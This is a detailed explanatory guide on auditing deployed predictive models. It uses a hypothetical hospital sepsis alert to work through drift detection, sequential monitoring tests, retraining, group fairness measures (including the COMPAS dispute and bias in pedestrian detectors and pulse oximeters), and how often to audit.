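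The reverse case, in which a model keeps its accuracy after deployment while its use harms patients, is more dangerous. If doctors withheld intensive care from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of them would die, and the predictions would look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that this can happen, and that lower accuracy can be a sign that the model is helping patients.

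Auditors need to know who received treatment, when, and whether the alert came first. They can compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores, but doctors tend to treat those who look sicker. Comparing wards with and without the alert avoids part of this problem. Withholding a random share of alerts would give the clearest answer, but is hard to justify once staff rely on them.

### How many patients reveal a fall in sensitivity

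Suppose the example alert's true sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The hospital has about 250 septic patients in a quarter and 83 in a month. At a sensitivity of 80%, the standard errors are:

- quarter: √(0.8 × 0.2/250) ≈ 2.5 percentage points
- month: √(0.8 × 0.2/83) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

A fall of 10 points is about 4 standard errors with a quarter's data and 2.3 with a month's. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the measured sensitivity is more than 1.96 standard errors below 80%, it has about a 96% chance of detecting the fall from a quarter's data and 61% from a month's. Monthly checks could give an earlier warning, but they also allow more false alarms. If the sensitivity stayed at 80%, each check would have about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over a year would be about 10% with quarterly checks and 26% with monthly ones.

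Dolin and colleagues distinguish between checking a model's performance against a fixed minimum, such as 80%, and checking it against the model's earlier performance minus a tolerated drop. An alert whose performance fell from 92% to 82% would meet the minimum but fail a rule that tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points. A hospital should use both standards, because a sharp fall needs an explanation even when the result is still acceptable.

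As in the suitability test, a lack of proof that the alert has failed does not show that it meets its requirement.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

The more often a hospital checks its model, the more false alarms it gets. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that daily checks at the usual 5% significance level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if the model is stable. This happens because ordinary tests assume a sample size fixed in advance and a single look at the result.

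Sequential tests remove this restriction. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one that works like a series of bets. For the example alert, the hospital would start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet on each septic patient that the alert will miss them. After t patients, the stake is:

M = (1 + λ(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ(zₜ − ε))

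Here z is 1 for a missed patient and 0 for a flagged one, ε is the highest acceptable miss rate (0.20), and λ sets the size of the bets. With λ = 0.625, each missed patient multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each flagged patient multiplies it by 0.875. At a miss rate of 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. At a higher miss rate, it tends to grow.

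The hospital raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For δ = 5%, the limit is 20. If the miss rate never exceeds 20%, the chance that the stake ever reaches this limit is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks it. If the miss rate is 30% from the start, the alarm comes after about 110 septic patients on average, or about six weeks.

The simple version is slow if the drift starts late. After a year at a miss rate of 20%, the stake would typically have shrunk to about a hundred-billionth of its initial size, and winning it back at a miss rate of 30% would take about another year. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by adjusting the bets to past results, so that betting stops while the average miss rate is at or below the limit. Their method can also average over only recent patients, which speeds up detection but makes false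 alarms more likely. Farran instead divides the initial stake among all possible starting dates, so that some of it is still available when the drift begins.

In a test on satellite images taken over several years, the betting method raised the alarm fastest among the methods that controlled false alarms. A plain running average of the errors sometimes raised it too early. In tests on 10,000 simulated data streams, Farran's method detected drift about as often as the best alternatives but took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input. It looks for changes in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so it does not detect poor calibration that was present from the start.

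Other sequential methods calculate a lower limit for the current error rate that stays valid however often it is checked. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a version that compares this rate with the error rate on the original data. This version ignores harmless drift, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues should not trigger a costly intervention. All these tests work best when correct answers arrive soon after the predictions. If diagnoses take a month, the alarm is delayed by a month too, whichever test is used.

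*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) defines auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". Under this proposal, people first turn a legal or safety requirement into a measurable constraint, such as a miss rate of at most 20%. Software then keeps estimating the risk that the deployed system violates it, and someone intervenes when the risk becomes too high. The findings guide the next version of the model, and the audit succeeds if that version meets the constraint.

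This would replace occasional impressions with explicit limits and error rates. It suits requirements that people can count, but Vadlamani and colleagues concede that safety often lacks an agreed definition. Their paper sets out a research agenda, not a tested system. Monitoring also can't reveal that a constraint is wrong, such as a miss rate based on a poor definition of sepsis, so auditors still have to examine it.

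### What hospitals have found

Practice is well behind these methods. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on putting responsible AI into practice and finds many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic operation.

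Counting how often a model runs can reveal serious faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for two of them dropped to zero, although neither had become less accurate. In one case, someone had renamed a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those images to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut the algorithm off.

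A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output. When it failed, specialists' median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Daily monitoring recorded the failures, but specialists reported them one at a time and could see no pattern. During the 2024 annual review, the team compared all the cases and traced most of the failures to new CT scanners, whose images were often too large or had very thin slices. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

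Luis and colleagues tested a way to monitor products without knowing the correct answers. For each finding, their software predicted from the patient's age and sex how likely the product was to report it. A cumulative sum chart then added up the evidence that the odds of the product reporting the finding had doubled or halved. The charts signalled drift in three findings for one product and one finding for the other. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for their number, so some of these signals may be due to chance. The raw data at the second trust could not be analysed because they expired after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them. Auditors should check that monitoring data are kept at least until the next audit.

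The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a larger scheme, Assess-AI, which ACR (2026) calls the first AI quality registry in the world. A language model extracts the findings from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares them with the AI product's output. The registry covers at least 12 uses, including the detection of brain haemorrhages and collapsed lungs. According to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*, hospitals receive reports, updated monthly, on how often the two agree, and can investigate disagreements locally. They can also compare their results with national benchmarks and similar facilities (ACR, *Assess-AI FAQs*). If agreement falls at one hospital but not at others with the same product, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner.

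However, agreement with the radiologist does not show that a product is accurate, because the registry also counts a success when both miss a haemorrhage. Radiologists may also come to follow the product. In the British simulation, doctors' agreement with the AI's output at one trust rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. There was no such rise at the other trust. The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so they could not tell justified reliance from over-reliance. Auditors using Assess-AI should therefore have experts read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output. ACR's announcement gives no figures on how many failing products the registry has caught.

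### Retraining, suppliers and retirement

Detecting drift is useful only if somebody can correct it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared ways of maintaining a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model had an average AUC of 0.875 over six years when it was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and then left unchanged. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893. Retraining it every quarter gave 0.892, so more frequent retraining brought no further benefit.

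The unchanged model's AUC was higher than the 0.860 it had scored on its training data, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. It still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right total. The example alert could fail in the same way, with a stable AUC but a threshold that no longer flags 80% of septic patients.

Retraining carries its own risks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that too much retraining can destabilise a model and too little lets it decay. If the alert has prevented sepsis in some patients, their records show dangerous readings followed by no sepsis, and a model retrained on them could learn that such readings are harmless. Each new version also needs its own tests and rules for approval. Dolin and colleagues object to models that update themselves continuously, partly because it is hard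 to reproduce a given version and trace an error.

The auditors should also find out whether the hospital depends on one supplier. They would ask who can retrain the alert, whether the training data and code still exist, and how long the supplier must provide support. If the supplier closed or dropped the product, the hospital might have a working model that nobody could repair.

Sometimes the right response is to retire the model. One of the Mayo Clinic algorithms whose count fell to zero outlined the prostate for radiotherapy. An alternative was already in use elsewhere in the clinic, so the team formally withdrew the old model instead of reconnecting it. A retirement plan for the example alert should specify how staff will watch for sepsis afterwards and who will keep the records for later investigations.

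### Energy use

Environmental sustainability must be measured separately, because drift tests do not measure it. A small model's energy use may be minor. If each of the example alert's 2.4 million scores a year took 10 joules, the total would be under 7 kilowatt-hours. Retraining, storage and large imaging models can use far more, so auditors should ask for metered figures that include failed runs. At the Mayo Clinic, oversized CT images often occupied the computers for more than an hour before the algorithm failed, so excluding them saved both computing and staff time.

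## Checking a model for bias

The example alert can meet its overall target and show no drift while performing poorly for group B, so auditors checking for bias measure its performance for each group separately. They need to choose the measure carefully, because the same model can appear fair by one common measure and biased by another.

### Three ways to compare groups

The simplest measure is the selection-rate ratio. If s is the share of a group that the model selects (or, in a hospital, flags), the ratio is:

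r = s(group B) / s(group A)

US employment regulators use this ratio to look for discrimination in hiring. Under their "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. Auditors can calculate the ratio without knowing which decisions were correct. This makes it suitable for hiring, where nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

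For the same reason, the ratio cannot reveal errors. Suppose the alert flags 3,315 of the 18,000 patients in group A and 368 of the 2,000 in group B. Both shares are 18.4%, so the ratio is 1. The alert could still flag 83% of septic patients in group A and only half of those in group B.

Equal error rates require the model to be wrong equally often in both groups:

P(flagged | septic, A) = P(flagged | septic, B)
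P(flagged | not septic, A) = P(flagged | not septic, B)

The first line compares sensitivity and the second compares false positive rates. The false negative rate is the share of septic patients that the alert misses, which equals 1 minus the sensitivity.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same risk in both groups:

P(septic | score = s, A) = P(septic | score = s, B) for every score s

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes calibration from predictive parity, which requires only that both groups have the same positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct). A calibrated score can fail this test if flagged patients in one group tend to have higher scores than those in the other.

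### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between these measures comes from the courts. COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and gives counts from which these rates follow:

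| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high score as White defendants who did not. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because high-scoring defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica answered that things look very different to people the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

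Both sides' numbers were correct. Chouldechova showed, with a short proof, that no score could have satisfied both sides. In a group of N people, let p be the base rate, meaning the share who reoffend (or have sepsis). Let FNR and FPR be the false negative and false positive rates, and PPV the positive predictive value.

1. The group contains pN true cases, and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them. The number of correct flags is therefore TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
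2. PPV is the share of flags that are correct, TP/(TP + FP), where FP is the number of wrong flags. Rearranged, this gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N non-cases, so FPR = FP/((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two results into the third cancels N and leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 45%, and for White defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 23%, as in the table. If Northpointe had built a score with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for both races, the last two factors would be equal, but p/(1 − p) would still differ, and the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. No threshold can make the PPV, FNR and false positive rate all equal across the two groups unless their base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

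The conflict is smaller when the base rates are closer together. If 5% of group A and 6% of group B had sepsis, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 22% in both groups would have false positive rates of 15% and 18%, a difference a hospital could accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several measures at once, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this tends to get easier as models improve.

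*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake in the COMPAS data that had raised the measured reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the positive predictive value (PPV) but hardly affected the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Likewise, auditors who add extra septic patients to a test set can still trust the model's measured sensitivity, but not its PPV.

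### Which measure to use when a missed case is the harm

A high COMPAS score can keep a defendant in jail, so a false positive harms the defendant most directly. With a sepsis alert or an emergency brake, the worst error is usually a missed case, so auditors should first compare sensitivity across groups.

Suppose the example alert has a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. It then misses 30 of group B's 100 septic patients each year, 10 more than it would at 80%. The alert would still pass the four-fifths rule used in hiring, because 70/80 is 0.875, which is above 0.8. But the miss rates are 30% in group B and 20% in group A, so a septic patient in group B is 1.5 times as likely to go unflagged.

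The criteria should require a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group and limit the gap between groups. If they required only equality, the supplier could meet them by making the alert worse for group A. They should also limit false alarms in each group, because false alarms wear out nurses, and a car that brakes without reason can cause a collision.

A difference in positive predictive value (PPV) between groups is often harmless, because it can come entirely from sepsis being more common in one group. In that case, forcing the PPVs to match would mean changing error rates that were already equal.

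Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct unequal sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an artificial score that is calibrated in both groups but has unequal error rates at every shared threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for group B alone gives both groups a false positive rate of about 27% and reduces group B's false negative rate to 26.6%. However, the same score can then raise an alarm for a patient in group B but not for one in group A. The hospital would also have to enter each patient's group into the live system, which may be unlawful for attributes such as race. Lowering the threshold for everyone until group B reaches 80% sensitivity avoids both problems but produces more false alarms.

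### Evidence from roads

Tests of pedestrian detectors show that the gap in missed cases between groups can be large. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled each pedestrian's age group and gender, and a third helped settle disagreements. The test included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, so it left out the hardest cases.

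On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all of them did worse on children. The detector that was best at finding adults missed 5.1% of them and 26.6% of children. A buyer who looked only at its overall miss rate would not notice the gap, because only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also found that an older generation of detectors did clearly worse on children.

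Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children more often than adults because children take up fewer pixels, and small objects are harder to detect. An auditor could check this by comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the gap disappeared, a sharper camera might help more than extra photographs of children. The unadjusted gap still belongs in the audit report, because a car that misses small pedestrians will miss more children.

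The detectors' errors also varied with the time of day. They missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women at night.

*Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a King's College London press release, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. In a later version of the study, the average miss rates were 29.7% for dark-skinned and 30.2% for light-skinned pedestrians, a difference that chance could explain. Three of the eight detectors missed significantly more of the light-skinned pedestrians. An auditor who relied on the press release would therefore report a bias that the later figures do not support. But those figures do not show that the detectors perform equally well for both groups, because they include only 789 dark-skinned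 pedestrians, and for a detector with a miss rate near 30%, a gap would have to exceed about 3.6 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared results by pose instead of demographic group. The detectors did worse on people who had straight elbows, had their legs together or were seen from the side. The last result is the most worrying, because a person seen from the side is typically crossing the road.

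In a sample this large, almost any difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference between two miss rates, m₁ and m₂, regardless of sample size:

h = 2 × (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

With 100,000 people in each group, miss rates of 10.5% and 10.0% differ by 3.7 standard errors, but the effect size, Cohen's h, is only about 0.02. For the average miss rates for children and adults in the earlier study, h is 0.43. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but this convention can mislead in safety work. Miss rates of 0.4% and 0.1% give an h of only 0.06, which looks negligible, even though people in one group are four times as likely to be missed. Auditors should report the number of extra people missed alongside any effect size.

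Detection is only the first step in avoiding a collision. According to *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), a car controlled by a language model can pick up human drivers' biases about whom to stop for. Auditors therefore need to test the car's braking and yielding as well as its camera software.

### Evidence from hospitals

In hospitals, bias can enter through a sensor before any model is involved. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the light. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the blood test found a true level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

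A sepsis alert that used these oximeter readings would receive falsely reassuring numbers more often for Black patients. Testing the software on stored readings would not reveal the cause, so auditors have to check the sensor against blood tests in each group of patients. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

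For chest X-rays, the main concern is underdiagnosis, in which a model labels a sick patient as healthy. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public X-ray collections and measured how often the models wrongly labelled patients who had a finding as "no finding". The rate was higher for women, for Black patients and for patients on Medicaid, the US insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some combinations of groups, such as Hispanic women.

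Other researchers objected that faulty labels and differences between the groups' data could explain part of this. The objection is serious because software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A 2025 study by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that newer models that learn from both images and text underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than radiologists did. Black women were among those with the highest rates of underdiagnosis.

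### How long a gap takes to show

Small groups make bias hard to detect. If the alert's sensitivity is a in group A and b in group B, and the groups have n and m septic patients, the standard error of the gap is:

√(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

With true sensitivities of 80% and 70%, the example hospital would see:

| Data | Septic patients, A and B | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detection |
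|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 225 and 25 | 9.5 points | 1.05 | 18% |
| One year | 900 and 100 | 4.8 points | 2.1 | 55% |
| Two years | 1,800 and 200 | 3.4 points | 3.0 | 84% |

The last column is the statistical power, the chance that the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A yearly audit would therefore miss this gap almost half the time, although the gap leaves ten more patients a year without a warning. Audits can detect larger gaps sooner. If the alert flagged 83% of septic patients in group A and 50% in group B, one quarter's data would reveal the gap about 90% of the time.

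The auditors need more septic patients from group B, which accounts for 92% of the squared standard error. More patients from group A would hardly help. A simple random sample of 200 septic patients would include only about 20 from group B. The auditors can instead review all septic patients from group B, combine several years if the model has not changed, or pool results with other hospitals that use the same version. Replacing the annual test with four separate quarterly tests would leave the chance of detecting the 10-point gap at least once at about 55%, but would raise the chance of a false alarm over the year from 5% to 19%.

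The low power also means that a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the model performs equally well for both groups. If the auditors measured 80% in group A and 75% in group B after a year, the difference would not be significant. But the 95% interval for the gap would run from −4 to 14 points, so group B could still be much worse off.

A stricter rule requires the supplier to show that the gap is smaller than a tolerated limit, such as 10 points. The alert passes only if the whole interval lies below the limit. This protects patients, but even an alert that was equally sensitive in both groups would pass only about 66% of the time on one year's data. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what to do while the evidence is incomplete, such as adding manual checks for patients in group B.

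### Testing many groups at once

Auditors usually compare more than two groups. As in the search for weak subgroups, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, even if the model is unbiased. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were the same, must be no higher than 0.0025. That requires a gap of about 3 standard errors and brings the chance of any false alarm back to just under 5%. The correction also lowers the tests' power, reducing the chance of detecting the 10-point gap in a year's data from 55% to 18%.

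The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less severe. It limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of any false finding. The auditors sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1 × 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. They accept every result up to the last one that is at or below its limit. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are:

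| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | No |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0125 | No |

If the other 15 are also above their limits, the auditors report three findings. They would have reported one with Bonferroni's correction and at least five with no correction.

For a safety-critical model, it makes sense to choose one or two comparisons before the audit, such as group A against group B, and test them at the full 5% significance level. The auditors can then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the wider search and use new data to follow up the results that don't pass it. Following up a false lead takes some of the clinicians' time, but patients continue to be harmed if the auditors dismiss a real gap.

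### Combined groups and misleading averages

Separate tests for race and sex can both come out perfectly while the model fails people in one combination of the two. In this example, the alert flags exactly 80% of septic patients in group A, in group B, among women and among men:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 370 of 450 | 350 of 450 | 720 of 900 |
| Group B | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 80 of 100 |
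| Total | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 800 of 1,000 |

Yet the model misses 40% of the septic women in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a general result from 2018 that auditing a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others.

Auditors cannot feasibly test every combination. Two groups, two sexes, four age bands and five wards make 80 combinations, with an average of 12 or 13 septic patients a year in each. Auditors have to choose the combinations where there is a medical reason or a previous complaint, and look for patterns in the rest by reading the missed cases.

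Averages over different uses of a model can hide bias in the same way, and the largest demonstration comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses data on 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of existing employees to determine whether to recommend the applicants.

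Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination require. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

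Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% failed this test, and 10.6% still failed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants in those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

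A model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs can look balanced on average, as Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of the disparities. The official guidance for New York City's bias-audit law appears to allow auditors to pool data across employers, which would also hide such disparities.

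The study covers a single vendor. Without an independent measure of who would have done the job well, the researchers could compare selection rates but not error rates. Adverse impact alone also does not prove that an employer broke the law. These limits do not change the lesson for auditors. If a supplier reports that its sepsis alert works equally well for all groups across 40 hospitals, each hospital still needs its own result, and large hospitals may need one for each ward.

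### Missing group data and biased labels

Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to before they can compare groups. In the hiring data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm as a result, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race.

Some organisations say that privacy prevents them from collecting such data. In *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias*, Hall (2022), an auditor at a law firm, considers this generally indefensible and points out that large US lenders have tested for bias for years without direct access to customers' race, often by inferring it from surname and ZIP code. For video and images, people may have to label everyone by hand, which is laborious and still involves guessing.

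Guessing patients' groups tends to make a gap in sensitivity look smaller. Suppose the auditors wrongly place 5% of group A's 900 septic patients in group B and 20% of group B's 100 in group A. The apparent group B then has 125 septic patients, 45 of them from group A, and its measured sensitivity is 73.6% instead of 70%. Group A's falls slightly, from 80% to 79.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 6, which would be much harder to detect. If the hospital has recorded some patients' groups, the auditors can compare these records with the guesses to estimate the error rate. They should also report patients with no recorded group separately, because patients too ill to answer questions at admission may be over-represented among them.

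Biased labels are harder to deal with because the measurements can look perfect. Suppose group B has 120 septic patients a year, but doctors never diagnose 20 of them, and the alert misses the same 20. If it flags 80 of the other 100, the recorded sensitivity is 80%, which meets the target, but the true sensitivity is 80/120, or 67%. The algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it had a similar fault. COMPAS may have one too, since ProPublica's data showed only whether the police had arrested someone again. If officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so is every measure that depends on them.

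No fairness formula can correct this, because every measure that uses outcomes depends on the recorded outcome being correct. The auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on the usual diagnosis. They could ask clinicians who can't see the alert's score or the original diagnosis to review a random sample of group B patients who were not diagnosed with sepsis. As in the search for missed cases, they would draw most of the sample from patients with signs of organ failure. To identify those signs, they should prefer blood tests to oximeter readings, which could carry the same bias into the review.

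## How often to audit and what should trigger an extra audit

If the example alert gets worse the day after an audit, the hospital may not find out until the next one. More frequent audits shorten that delay, but each one costs money and gives the auditors fewer new patients to judge the alert by.

### What a shorter interval gains and costs

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% just after an audit. The hospital has 1,000 septic patients a year, so the alert misses up to 100 extra patients before a yearly audit and up to 25 before a quarterly one. If N is the number of septic patients a year, d the fall in sensitivity and T the interval in years, the largest number of extra missed patients is:

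N × d × T

The alert's performance can fall at any time between audits, so on average the fall goes undetected for half the interval. In that time, it causes the alert to miss 50 patients with yearly audits and 12 or 13 with quarterly ones. The auditors then need time to report and the supplier needs time to fix the fault. If that takes two months, the alert misses another 17 patients, however often the hospital audits it.

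The auditors also have to detect the fall from the audit data. The table uses the same alarm rule as the drift checks, 1.96 standard errors below 80%. It assumes that the fall happens just after an audit and that each audit covers all septic patients since the last one.

| Interval | Septic patients per audit | Chance that one audit detects the fall | Extra patients missed before detection, on average | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
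|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1,000 | over 99% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Quarter | 250 | 96% | 26 | 10% |
| Month | 83 | 61% | 14 | 26% |

Monthly audits find the fall soonest, even though they often need a second attempt, but they also raise the most false alarms.

The cost of each avoided miss rises steeply as audits become more frequent. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and a fall like this happens once every five years. Moving from yearly to quarterly audits adds three audits a year and avoids about 37 missed patients per fall, at about $20,000 per patient. Moving from quarterly to monthly audits adds eight more a year and avoids at most about 8 missed patients per fall, at $240,000 or more per patient. The prices are invented, but the pattern holds for any model, because each cut in the interval saves less time than the one before.

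A yearly audit can miss a recent fall in sensitivity. If the fall came three months before the audit, the sensitivity for the whole year would be 77.5%, and the auditors would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The last quarter's results alone would almost certainly show the fall. The auditors should therefore break the year's results down by quarter as well as averaging them, which takes little extra work.

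No single interval suits every measurement. Three months of data are enough to detect a 10-point fall in overall sensitivity, but usually not a 10-point gap between groups A and B. Counting missing laboratory results can reveal a fault within a day.

### A different interval for each kind of evidence

A proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models starts from the same observation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) match the timing of each check to how fast the thing checked can change. Applied to the example alert, their three-part scheme could look like this:

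| Timing | At a frontier AI company | For the example alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deep review every six or twelve months | Governance, safety culture, security, how managers approve releases | Label quality, gaps between groups, how staff respond to alarms, whether anyone can still repair the model |
| Review after an event | Training runs, new releases, incidents | A retrained version, a new blood analyser, a new ward, a serious incident |
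| Continuous automatic checks | Configuration, drift, users' behaviour | The version in use, missing inputs, alarm counts, the running test of sensitivity |

Besides the speed of change, Brundage and colleagues want the timing to reflect how much risk a change could add and how sure the auditors need to be. A lead auditor combines the evidence from all three parts, so that the deep review in June, for example, takes account of a drift alarm in March.

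The scheme carries over well to hospitals if the duty to report changes covers the hospital's laboratory, purchasing department and wards as well as the supplier. A frontier AI company itself makes many of the changes that could invalidate an audit of its models, so the auditors can ask it to announce them. But many of the changes that affect the example alert happen at the hospital, and the supplier may never hear that the laboratory has replaced its analyser.

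A software update can reach a whole fleet of cars within days, so each new version has to be reviewed before release. Roads can also change on any day without anyone telling the manufacturer, so continuous checks matter more for cars than in hospitals.

Cost limits how much of the scheme a hospital can copy. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even their least demanding audit of a frontier company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take several weeks to a few months. An audit of a sepsis alert is much narrower, but a hospital may run dozens of models. Hospitals that use the same version of a model could split the cost of one in-depth review of the supplier and pay separately only for tests on their own patients.

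### When a finding stops being valid

Under the same proposal, an audit finding would lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would be invalid until someone reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

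For the example alert, the main finding might be that version 2.3, at a threshold of 0.40, flags at least 80% of septic adults on wards 1 to 12. This finding would depend on conditions such as the hospital keeping its present blood analyser, definition of sepsis and rule for missing results. Software can check the version and threshold every hour. The hospital should make a named person responsible for reporting changes to the other conditions.

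Some conditions should be stated as a range. For example, the finding that 22% of alarms are correct assumes that 5% of patients have sepsis. If that share varies between 4% and 6%, between 18% and 25% of alarms will be correct, and the hospital could accept that range in advance. Each finding also needs an expiry date, because nobody can list every assumption.

A change rarely invalidates the whole audit. After a laboratory replaces its analyser, the model's measured sensitivity no longer applies, but the estimate of wrong labels in the old training data remains valid. Auditors who record the conditions under which each finding holds can repeat only the affected tests.

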